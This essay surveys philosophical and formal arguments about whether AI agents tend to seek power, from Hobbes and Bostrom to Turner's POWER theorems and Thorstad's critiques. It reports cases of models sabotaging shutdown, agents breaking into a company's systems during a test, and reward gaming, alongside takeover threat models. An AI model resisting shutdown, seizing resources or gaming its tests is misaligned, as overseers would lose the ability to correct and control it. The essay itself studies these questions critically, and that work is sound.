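The idea is much older than AI. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that people generally have a "restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. He argued that even someone content with moderate power must acquire more to secure the means to live well that he already has. Hobbes also thought that happiness means moving from one desire to the next, so people want to secure the way to things they will desire later. Kings protect their position with laws at home and wars abroad, then want other things, such as fame, ease or admiration for their skill in some art.

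But the same chapter describes people who do not seek power for themselves. Those who want ease or pleasure tend to obey a common power, meaning a government, rather than rely on themselves for protection. So do those who want knowledge, because they need leisure. Men who want military command tend to stir up trouble, since only war offers military honour. So whether someone seeks power or submits to another's depends partly on what he wants.

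John Rawls made all-purpose means part of his theory of justice in 1971. He held that rational people want *primary goods*, which include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, whatever else they want. In his theory, people choose principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own aims. They can still compare principles by how each would distribute primary goods.

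Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel who replied to Strauss) and Adina Schwartz objected in 1973 that primary goods serve some ways of life better than others. Wealth and wide opportunities are very useful to someone with an individual plan of life, but less useful to someone whose idea of a good life requires a close community with shared beliefs. Rawls had pointed out that nobody has to accept more wealth than he wants, but a resource that helps most people can still make some goals harder to achieve, even for someone who declines it. A monk can give his money away, but his monastery may still empty if higher incomes give the other monks better prospects elsewhere.

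Philosophers have usually drawn reassuring conclusions from all-purpose means, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common reading of Kant, for example, everybody sometimes needs help and so has a reason to want a world in which people help each other. Writers on AI have drawn more alarming conclusions, partly because an advanced AI system might not need anyone's help.

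### From a chess robot to power over humanity

Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument on his website, explains that the robot would want resources because it needs computers to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors. Copies of itself would protect it against damage.

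The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defended the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Very intelligent agents might therefore want very strange things. But he thought most of them would still have reason to preserve themselves, keep their final goals unchanged, improve their own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate the decimals of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate possible threats, including people.

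The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a central place to power, which is not a separate item on Bostrom's list. His paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power. He imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This is harmful, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid.

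Carlsmith's main hypothesis is that advanced systems with faulty objectives will by default tend to seek power in ways their designers did not intend. His basic reason is that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and "is so almost by definition". Yet he says the hypothesis is empirical rather than conceptual. The grid system, for example, might never consider plans that involve gaining power.

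These two statements are compatible only if we separate two uses of the word "power". If power means whatever puts an agent in a better position to achieve its objectives, it is useful by definition, but nobody can say what it consists of without knowing the objectives. Carlsmith's examples of what a power-seeking system might do include getting money, copying itself and taking control of factories, all of which an observer can recognise without knowing what the system wants. The argument starts treating power as independent of goals when it moves from the definition to these examples. Under the definition, power is useful to a chess robot, but that power might consist of a good opening book rather than a factory.

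Carlsmith connects the two with the factual claim that money, energy, infrastructure and similar resources are useful for a very wide variety of objectives. This is plausible, but it is a claim about goals in general, so testing it requires deciding which objectives to consider and how much weight to give each.

### Gallow's dilemma

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar objection in the form of a dilemma. He first supposes that power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any downside. Power is then useful, but only in the way that birthday candles would be useful if having them had no downside. Nobody concludes from this that advanced AI systems will carry birthday candles. If we don't know an agent's ends, we don't know what its power would consist of.

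One can instead define power as having more options. The claim that power is useful is then empirical, and it is not always true. Choosing among more options takes more time, and other people may resent someone who has many more options than they do. If power means particular resources, such as money or computers, one also has to show that they are useful for the goals in question.

A longer menu of options will often do an agent little harm, because the agent can ignore most of them. Resentment is a more serious drawback, since other people react to what an agent could do, even if it doesn't intend to do it. But these examples show only that options sometimes have drawbacks, which someone who believes in instrumental convergence can accept. The dilemma shows that the definition of power cannot supply the evidence for that thesis, but it doesn't refute the thesis.

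Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he would probably fail.

A calculation shows how far apart the two claims can be. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it achieves a certain goal, and must decide whether to seek more power first. Seeking power is worthwhile if

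qH + (1 − q)F > N

Suppose an agent's chance of achieving its goal is 0.6 with what it has now (N), 0.9 if it gains the extra power (H), and 0.1 if it tries to gain power and fails (F). Let q be the probability that the attempt succeeds. Having the power would raise the agent's chance, but if q is 0.5, trying to gain it lowers that chance to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The agent should seek power only if q is greater than 0.625.

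### Are resources fungible, and what do they cost?

If resources are fungible, H will be high for many different goals. Baldwin thought that people exaggerate how fungible states' resources are, and the same may be true of an AI system's. Sharadin gives energy as a favourable example, because an agent can use it or sell what it doesn't need. But selling requires buyers, and money is useful only while other people accept it, so a chess robot that had disempowered humanity could not use money to hire a chess tutor.

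Energy and computers would still be useful without anyone to trade with, but mainly for goals that require a lot of physical work or calculation. For example, a power station would be little help to an agent that wanted two estranged brothers to forgive each other.

The argument also assumes that an agent can gain resources without giving up much that it values. Carlsmith considers the objection that most people don't seek much power. He replies that most people would gain too little from trying to start a billion-dollar company to make it worthwhile, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people seek power less than they might because it is usually hard to get, and because law and ethics restrain them. A much more capable agent might find most resources as easy to get as the cheque.

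Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low assumes something about the agent's desires. This is right about some costs but not others. An expert hacker is more likely than a novice to break into a bank's computers, whatever either wants to do with the money, so greater ability can raise q without any assumption about goals. But the agent's goals determine whether it matters that the break-in takes an hour or harms somebody. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the milk.

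### Is more always better?

An agent that wants a million dollars for one purpose may have no use for a second million. Sharadin approaches this by asking what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. The obvious answer, that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, requires a baseline for comparison, which is surprisingly hard to specify.

Suppose the comparison is with doing nothing. Then doing nothing could never promote a goal, since it cannot be more likely to succeed than itself. Yet a job applicant who will be hired unless he pesters the department promotes his goal by doing nothing. Sharadin finds similar problems with other fixed comparisons, and concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. In symbols, doing A rather than B promotes a goal if

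P(goal, given A) > P(goal, given B)

Bostrom's argument has to specify which amounts of resources an agent is choosing between. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than none promotes almost any goal, but that is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two options, and it could usually acquire a moderate amount instead. Acquiring an extreme rather than a moderate amount would be dangerous in many more situations, but there are many goals it doesn't promote. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class should avoid extreme wealth.

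Sharadin compares the argument to the alarming claim that, whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This claim gives people a reason to fear Brett only if those are likely to be his only options.

The comparison is useful, but it makes Bostrom's argument look weaker than it is. A rational agent compares all its options and picks the best. A defender of the argument therefore needs to show that the best plan for a typical goal involves acquiring a great deal, but doesn't need to claim that the agent will face a choice between everything and nothing.

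One argument that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power is that success is rarely certain. If a dollar gives someone who wants gum a 99 per cent chance of getting it, more resources might raise the chance slightly, for example by letting them send a second buyer to another shop. An agent that cared about nothing else and could get resources for free would take them for even a tiny improvement, but one satisfied with 99 per cent would stop at a dollar. The prediction that an agent will seek more power therefore depends on both its goal and whether it tries to maximise its chance of success.

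Hobbes suggests another argument. A person who would be content with moderate means may need more in order to keep them, as a shopkeeper in a lawless town needs money for guards as well as stock. This reason for seeking power depends on threats rather than on the size of the goal. It bears on Sharadin's suggestion that we could make extreme acquisition unnecessary by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. The guarantee would work for many modest goals, but only if the agent expected people to honour it. (For similar reasons, Hobbes thought that people needed a common power to protect them.)

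Bostrom's examples mostly involve what Sharadin calls open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi, where an agent can always use another computer. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that even for those that are, pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways. He is right that whether extreme resources are worth pursuing has to be settled case by case, because it depends on q and F as well as H.

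He also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world resemble the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain it counts brings the world closer to that goal, but buying a computer does not. This account supports Bostrom even less. But it seems to imply that buying a train ticket to Rome does not promote the goal of being there, so it is a poor account of instrumental goals unless one combines it with probability, as its defenders usually do.

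### Does one agent's gain have to be another's loss?

Hobbes wrote that competition for riches, honour or command leads to enmity, because each competitor gets what he wants by killing, subduing or displacing the others. Gallow objects that if power means the ability to achieve one's own ends, we have no reason to think an AI system's power and humanity's are zero-sum. For example, two people who teach each other their languages both become able to do more.

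Conflict is harder to avoid when power means control of physical things, since two people cannot both use the same steel. But the amount of conflict depends on how much each of them needs. An agent that needed only as many decimals of pi as one laptop could calculate would take almost nothing from anyone, while one that wanted as many decimals as possible might eventually compete with people for everything they use. This assumption therefore depends largely on whether an agent's goal is always better served by having more.

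Control of an off switch is an exception. If a chess robot can stop its owner from switching it off, the owner has lost that ability, however few resources the robot's goal requires. So power over a particular person or machine can be zero-sum even when the goals it serves are modest.

### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three:

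1. **Goal realisation.** There are several things that would increase an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

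Thorstad grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the fact that something would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't imply that the agent will pursue it. Nor does pursuing something imply pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

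In Gallow's billionaire example, he is put off by the effort and the risk of failure, which a more capable agent might not face. Thorstad stipulates that the robbery would succeed, but his other goals still stop him. If an agent's other goals can outweigh the usefulness of power, knowing that power would help with one goal isn't enough to predict that the agent will seek it.

A defender of the argument can reply that this restraint comes from good goals, while the argument is about systems with faulty goals. Carlsmith accepts that ethical constraints restrain people, and that an AI system's objectives could specify which ways of gaining power are acceptable. So the bank robbery example shows that the right goals would prevent the problem, but not that AI systems will have those goals.

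Thorstad answers that the faults would have to be very large. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would have a faulty goal but threaten nobody. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm. The known examples of faulty goals are mostly mistakes by simple systems. For example, a system rewarded for leaving as few visibly dry tomato plants as possible put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

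Thorstad thinks language models are less likely to misunderstand people in this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

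This is some evidence that such systems understand what people mean. But a con artist also understands honesty and can explain why fraud is wrong. A system's answers in a conversation are weaker evidence than its actions during a long task when it has access to computers and money. Thorstad's point about the size of the fault is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how any particular model answers.

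A defender can also question whether the argument needs catastrophic goal pursuit. In the version of Carlsmith's argument that Thorstad quotes, one premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and another is that this problem will grow until it disempowers humanity. That could happen if one unusual system succeeded, or if many systems each took a little control and none sought all of it. Thorstad's criticism is therefore strongest against the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Someone who thinks only that the risk is serious could accept that most intelligent agents would never try to disempower humanity.

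Such a person still has to say why even a few systems would have goals of the dangerous kind, and this depends on how people train them. Carlsmith says that training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe. He doubts that this will be enough, because the system would have to plan competently for its objective while consistently overlooking one effective way of achieving it. He nevertheless counts this part of his argument among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. (Thorstad also criticises a mathematical version of the argument, which averages over many reward functions.)

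### Power-seeking in tests of AI systems

In Carlsmith's main experimental example, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to use the blocks to barricade themselves in a room, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the barricade. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them.

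The hiders had no direct use for the ramp. They took it because the other team would have used it, which is close to Hobbes's reason for seeking more power than one needs. But the game is zero-sum by design, and as Carlsmith notes, the researchers were not trying to discourage the agents from taking things. The experiment shows that agents can learn to control objects as a means to one task, but not that they would want ramps in a game where ramps were useless.

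In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an attempt to score power-seeking directly. It consists of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes in total. An agent chooses what a character does, and labels on the scenes record harm to others, unethical acts and gains in economic, physical and other kinds of power. Pan and colleagues compared each agent's totals with those of an agent that chose at random. They found some tension between winning rewards in the games and behaving ethically, and reduced it by steering the agents towards less harmful choices.

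The labels count gains in power regardless of what the agent wanted the power for, so they are close to a goal-free measure. This makes the scores easy to compare but hard to interpret. A game may reward a player for becoming a general, in which case an agent that becomes one is pursuing the game's goal. An agent that seized an army in a game about growing roses would be better evidence of a tendency to seek power whatever the goal.

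Other tests concern self-preservation. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in one case in up to 97 per cent of runs. The models sometimes did this even when told not to interfere. How often depended on how clear the instructions were and on whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had re-examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that in their tests the models were mostly trying to finish the task.

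In August 2026, the research organisation METR reached a similar conclusion about a real incident. OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and METR reported that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Such findings aren't evidence against instrumental convergence, which is the thesis that many different tasks give agents a reason to seek the same means, not that agents have a general drive for power. A system that resists shutdown only to finish its task is behaving as Omohundro said the chess robot would. The important question is how many tasks have this effect, and researchers could investigate it by keeping the resource the same and changing the task. An agent that sought extra computing power only when it would help would be seeking power as a means, while one that sought it even when it was no use would be treating it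 as something like a final goal.

A simple version of this has already happened. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

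## Power as average success over many reward functions

An experiment can give an agent only a few of its possible tasks, but in a simplified world mathematics can cover all of them at once. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) holds an environment fixed, varies the agent's rewards, and proves theorems about which actions would usually be best. Omohundro, Bostrom and Stuart Russell had predicted that highly intelligent agents would seek power, while critics such as Yann LeCun suspected them of imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues wanted to know how much of the prediction follows from the structure of an agent's environment.

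### Rewards, discounting and optimal policies

Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a building. It can switch itself off permanently, take the left passage to a workshop, or take the right passage to either a library or a garden. Once it enters the workshop, library or garden, it can't leave.

Computer scientists would model this as a Markov decision process. The robot's possible situations are *states*, and the moves available in each state are its *actions*. A reward function gives every state a number, which the robot receives at each step it spends there. The off state has a reward too, which the robot keeps receiving after it switches itself off. This reward represents how much a goal favours the robot's being off.

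A discount factor, γ (gamma), makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step from now and 0.81 if two steps from now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* earns the highest discounted total reward, on average if chance is involved.

### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the view, which they take from philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each reward function as a goal and define the power of a state s as follows, using capitals to mark their technical sense:

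POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s, so it measures how well the agent could achieve one particular goal from there. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can't change the fact that it is already there. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, and someone has to choose that distribution.

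The factor at the front turns a total into a reward per step. An agent that receives 1 at every step, starting with the next one, has a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the total is 9 and the factor is 1/9, so the result is 1. Without the factor, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

In the simplest case, the agent can reach any of k lasting outcomes in one step. It does best by going to the outcome with the highest reward and staying there, so its POWER is the average of the highest of the k rewards. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The k rewards then divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average highest reward, and therefore the agent's POWER, is k/(k + 1).

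The off state therefore has a POWER of 1/2, because the robot can only stay off. The right passage has 2/3, because the robot can choose between the library and the garden. A third room there would raise this to 3/4. Each additional outcome adds less than the last, but the states rank in the same order as they would under empowerment or a plain count of outcomes.

POWER differs from a count when the agent can reach a state but not remain in it. Suppose the robot could stay in the library but had to return there after each step in the garden, so that it could spend at most half its time in the garden. If γ is very close to 1, its POWER in the library is about 0.58, which is between the values for one lasting outcome and two.

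V\* also assumes that the agent knows the best policy. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give strange results. For example, a policy of choosing the winning lottery ticket exists, but few people would say they have the power to win the lottery. They offer a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a place with two outcomes that are easy to find, or to a place with one easy outcome and two that each require finding one action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the first place scores 2/3 and the second 3/4 for an agent that knows everything. For an agent that will never find the hidden actions, the first place still scores 2/3, but the second scores only 1/2. The second version would also count someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe as unable to open it.

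The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Suppose the robot can go straight to a landing that leads to two rooms, or to a hall that leads to the same landing and also to a third room. If γ is very close to 1, the hall has a POWER of 3/4 and the landing 2/3. But two times out of three, the best room is one of the two off the landing, and the robot does better to go straight to the landing. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the state with more POWER can be a detour for most goals.

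### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends heavily on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function gave 1 to the off state and 0 to everything else, the off state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues point this out, and they count permutations to explain the sense in which the off state still has less POWER than a state with more options.

Four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned in 24 ways to being off, the workshop, the library and the garden, one to each. A permutation reassigns the same four numbers among these outcomes. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, in which each permutation counts as a vote for the state that has more POWER under it. They say a result holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting numbers, at least as many permutations count for it as against it.

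Their two main theorems for any discount factor are roughly these:

1. If the futures open from one state include a copy of the futures open from another, then for most reward functions the first state has at least as much POWER.
2. If the futures that follow one action include a copy of the futures that follow another, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as good a choice. This requires that the agent has no other way into the places these actions lead to.

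(They state both theorems for distributions of reward functions, of which a single reward function is the simplest case.)

One set of futures includes a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first. At the fork, the left passage matches the right passage and the workshop matches the library, while the garden has no match. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the two passages, and those of the workshop and the library, makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour going right as going left.

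### The shutdown example

The second theorem doesn't settle whether the robot will switch itself off. The robot would start receiving the off state's reward at the next step, but it would receive a room's reward only after walking down a passage, so no relabelling makes the futures match. Turner and colleagues therefore use a further result about agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which a short walk doesn't affect. At the fork, being off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 permutations and one of the three rooms has it in the other 18, so the robot should avoid shutdown in three-quarters of them.

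Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, with the usual score removed. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him and the game stays in its final position. If he goes right, he can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although hardly any of them resemble the usual score.

But in the robot's case, the same calculation applies to the library, which also has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 permutations, so the robot should usually avoid it too. The robot usually avoids shutdown because we compared one outcome with three. In a more realistic building, the robot could leave the library, so it could avoid ending up there and still visit. A state that the agent can never leave is different, because entering it gives up everything else.

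Keeping options open can also be harmless or even welcome. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, since breaking it would leave fewer options open.

The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees everything relevant, and that its policy is optimal, which trained systems rarely achieve. The paper only conjectures that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it gives no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

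Thorstad thinks this gap matters more than the proofs. An agent with a lot of POWER is well placed to achieve many goals, which might include helping humanity or saving whales. The theorems therefore do not support the strongest of his three claims, that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An agent that resists shutdown takes power over the off switch away from people, but that is much less than taking control of everything, and the theorems don't show that an agent would go that far.

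### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks what happens if we replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state might correspond to an internal activity such as counting sheep.

Suppose we replace the robot's off switch with a Dreamland that has 97 states. There are now 100 lasting outcomes, and the highest reward is in Dreamland for 97 per cent of the permutations. By the same reasoning that led us to expect resistance to shutdown, we should expect the robot to go to Dreamland and stay there.

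Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument can respond in two ways, and that both have problems. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because engineers only have to build a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them about equally. Dreamland then counts as roughly one outcome, and the robot avoids it in three-quarters of the cases, as before. But if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

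The first response fails because building Dreamland would not make a robot that wants to look after the garden any safer. The robot would not give up the garden just because there are 97 ways to count sheep.

The second response is better than Thorstad allows. A defender can say that we should count outcomes separately only if an agent's plausible goals distinguish between them. Many goals distinguish a library from a garden, but hardly any distinguish the forty-first sheep from the forty-second. This is a sensible way to count, and it may still give shutdown a small share. But the result then depends on how we divide outcomes, and we have to justify that division by saying what agents are likely to want. The permutations don't provide that information, because they treat every state alike.

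### Do permuted rewards predict behaviour?

An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on permutations of them, so Thorstad calls the permutations "motivationally inert". He thinks luck is the most natural way to connect them with behaviour. If most permutations of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, perhaps it could easily have ended up with one of those instead, and many similar agents will end up with one.

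He doubts this for agents that learn their values. He would help an old lady across the road rather than rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values these four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we assign the four numbers to the outcomes in every possible order, a crime comes out best in three-quarters of the cases, the same proportion in which the robot avoids shutdown. But nobody would conclude that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. He did not get his values at random from his upbringing, and adding more crimes to the list would not have made him more likely to become a criminal.

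Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power if we know nothing else about it, but that designers usually try to specify a good one, which may be hard. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The danger now comes from the difficulty of specifying what we want. Counting the reward functions that favour seeking power shows only how many ways designers could fail, and we can infer little from that about how likely they are to fail unless we know how well they can specify what they want.

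### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. It considers any decision procedure with adjustable parameters, such as a reward function. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if every parameter setting that makes it choose from the first set can be rearranged into one that makes it choose from the second.

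Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose he values dying at 10 and the fruits at 5 and 0. Swapping the values of dying and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping the values of dying and the apple makes the apple best. Each setting that leads him to die therefore corresponds to two that keep him alive. They prove more generally that if there are n suitable swaps, and these never produce the same setting twice, the settings that favour the larger set of outcomes outnumber the others by at least n to 1. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that at least as many settings would favour the larger set as the smaller one. For the robot at the fork, n is 3.

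The procedure need not involve a goal. In another example, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if it is 1 and lives otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five settings in which he survives, compared with one in which he dies. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that chooses death whatever its setting, because that procedure is not retargetable.

Because the theorem is this general, we can't use it to predict how often Pac-Man will survive. If someone rolls a fair die to choose the setting, he will survive five times out of six, but if someone who wants him dead sets it to 1, he will die every time. The theorem is true in both cases. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, since people want to direct the same system to many tasks. That is plausible, but people who can do so may also be able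 to direct the system to shut down when they ask.

### Agents that have been through training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind address this problem by asking which goals remain possible after training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

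Krakovna and Kramar imagine that a trained agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to other states it has never visited. Training does not constrain the rewards of unvisited states, so permuting those rewards turns one goal compatible with training into another. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for an unvisited state the agent can keep returning to gives a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With n such returnable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside, so with nine the share is at least 90 per cent.

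They assume that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach a room in one step and stay there, shutdown is the better choice only if its reward is more than ten times the room's reward per step. They also assume that no reward is negative, so continuing can never be worse than receiving nothing. The goal of avoiding harm to people would be hard to represent under these conditions, because it may require the agent to stop before something bad happens.

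Krakovna and Kramar's most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. They call this a simplification and would like others to relax it. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt it. If the agent had drawn its goal at random, the rewards for the new positions would have been unrelated to anything it had learned, and it would probably have gone somewhere arbitrary. Instead, it ran to the end of the level, as it had always done. Training had made this wrong goal much more likely than most of the goals in the set.

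### Turner's later assessment

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, at first drew strong conclusions from them. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. He also thought it about 70 per cent likely that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, although he did not base that estimate on the theorems alone.

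In the same year he began to argue that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli summarise the point in a footnote: rewards change the network during training, and so affect how it will behave in new situations, but nothing ensures that it will try to obtain reward. If so, a theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function does not directly describe a system trained with it.

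By 2024 Turner had become much more critical. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (Turner 2024), he listed "power-seeking", "optimal" and "reward" among the words that mislead people who think about AI, and wrote that much of the case for AI accidents comes down to "a set of subtle word games". In a reply to a reader, he estimated that he had probably lost about 3,000 hours to such word games. He has also said elsewhere that he wrote two papers on irrelevant counting arguments.

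The words he lists are prominent in his own theorems. Without them, the result about the fork is that if we shuffle some numbers among the places in a building, the largest number will usually end up in the part with more places. This is just as true, but it sounds much less like a prediction about machines. Some readers replied that suggestive words do not make an argument wrong, and that critics should address the reasoning instead. They are right, and the reasoning does have a weak step, which is the inference from how many reward functions favour an action to how likely a trained system is to take it.

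Turner has also endorsed an argument that this kind of step fails in ordinary machine learning. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible pairs. Almost all the functions that give the right answers to those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail on nearly every new problem, but in fact networks learn to add. We therefore can't predict what training will produce by counting functions, because we need to know which ones training favours. The example counts against the random choice of goals that Krakovna and Kramar assume, but it doesn't show that trained systems will accept shutdown, since training might favour goals for which staying on is useful.

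### Does POWER leave goals out?

POWER is a goal-general measure, but its definition includes reward functions, and calculating it requires choosing how likely each one is. If all the probability is on one reward function, POWER becomes a goal-relative measure. Choosing the probabilities need not involve a moral judgement, since an engineer who wants obedient robots and a saboteur who doesn't would get the same figure from the same distribution.

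The results depend on assumptions about goals, even though they often seem to depend only on the layout of the environment. The formula k/(k + 1) gives the same order as a count of outcomes only because it treats every outcome's reward alike. Suppose we think there is a 70 per cent chance that the robot's designers will succeed in making it prefer being off, and that otherwise it will get one of the 24 permutations at random. The chance that it should switch itself off then rises from 25 per cent to 77.5 per cent (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25), although the building hasn't changed.

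The theorems also involve this choice, even though they hold for any starting distribution. To say that something holds for "most" reward functions, one has to give every permutation the same weight, as voting indices do with combinations of votes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others.

When one set of options contains another, we can compare them without weighting the goals, so adding a third room to the right passage cannot lower its POWER under any distribution. The right passage and the off state are harder to compare, because being off is not one of the robot's options in the library or the garden. The first theorem ranks them by matching the off state with the library, so it gives a goal that favours being off the same weight as one that favours the library.

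## Tarsney's proof that power cannot rank every pair of positions

Turner and colleagues compare two positions by checking whether the set of futures available from one contains a copy of the set available from the other. For many pairs, neither set contains a copy of the other, so their theorems make no prediction. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proved that no definition of power can give a prediction for every pair. If we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, then for some pairs of positions no ranking can predict which one the agent is more likely to choose.

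Gallow and Thorstad had argued that the instrumental convergence claim that agents tend to seek power lacked support. Tarsney thought there was something right in the claim, so he tried to state it precisely enough to prove part of it.

### Lotteries and random agents

Agents rarely control outcomes completely, so Tarsney describes a position by the *lotteries* it offers. A lottery is a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a town will get a hospital, a school or a bridge, and an official will draw one of them from a hat. An agent that can't influence the draw faces a single lottery, with a probability of 1/3 for each project. An agent that can influence it can choose among several lotteries. For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

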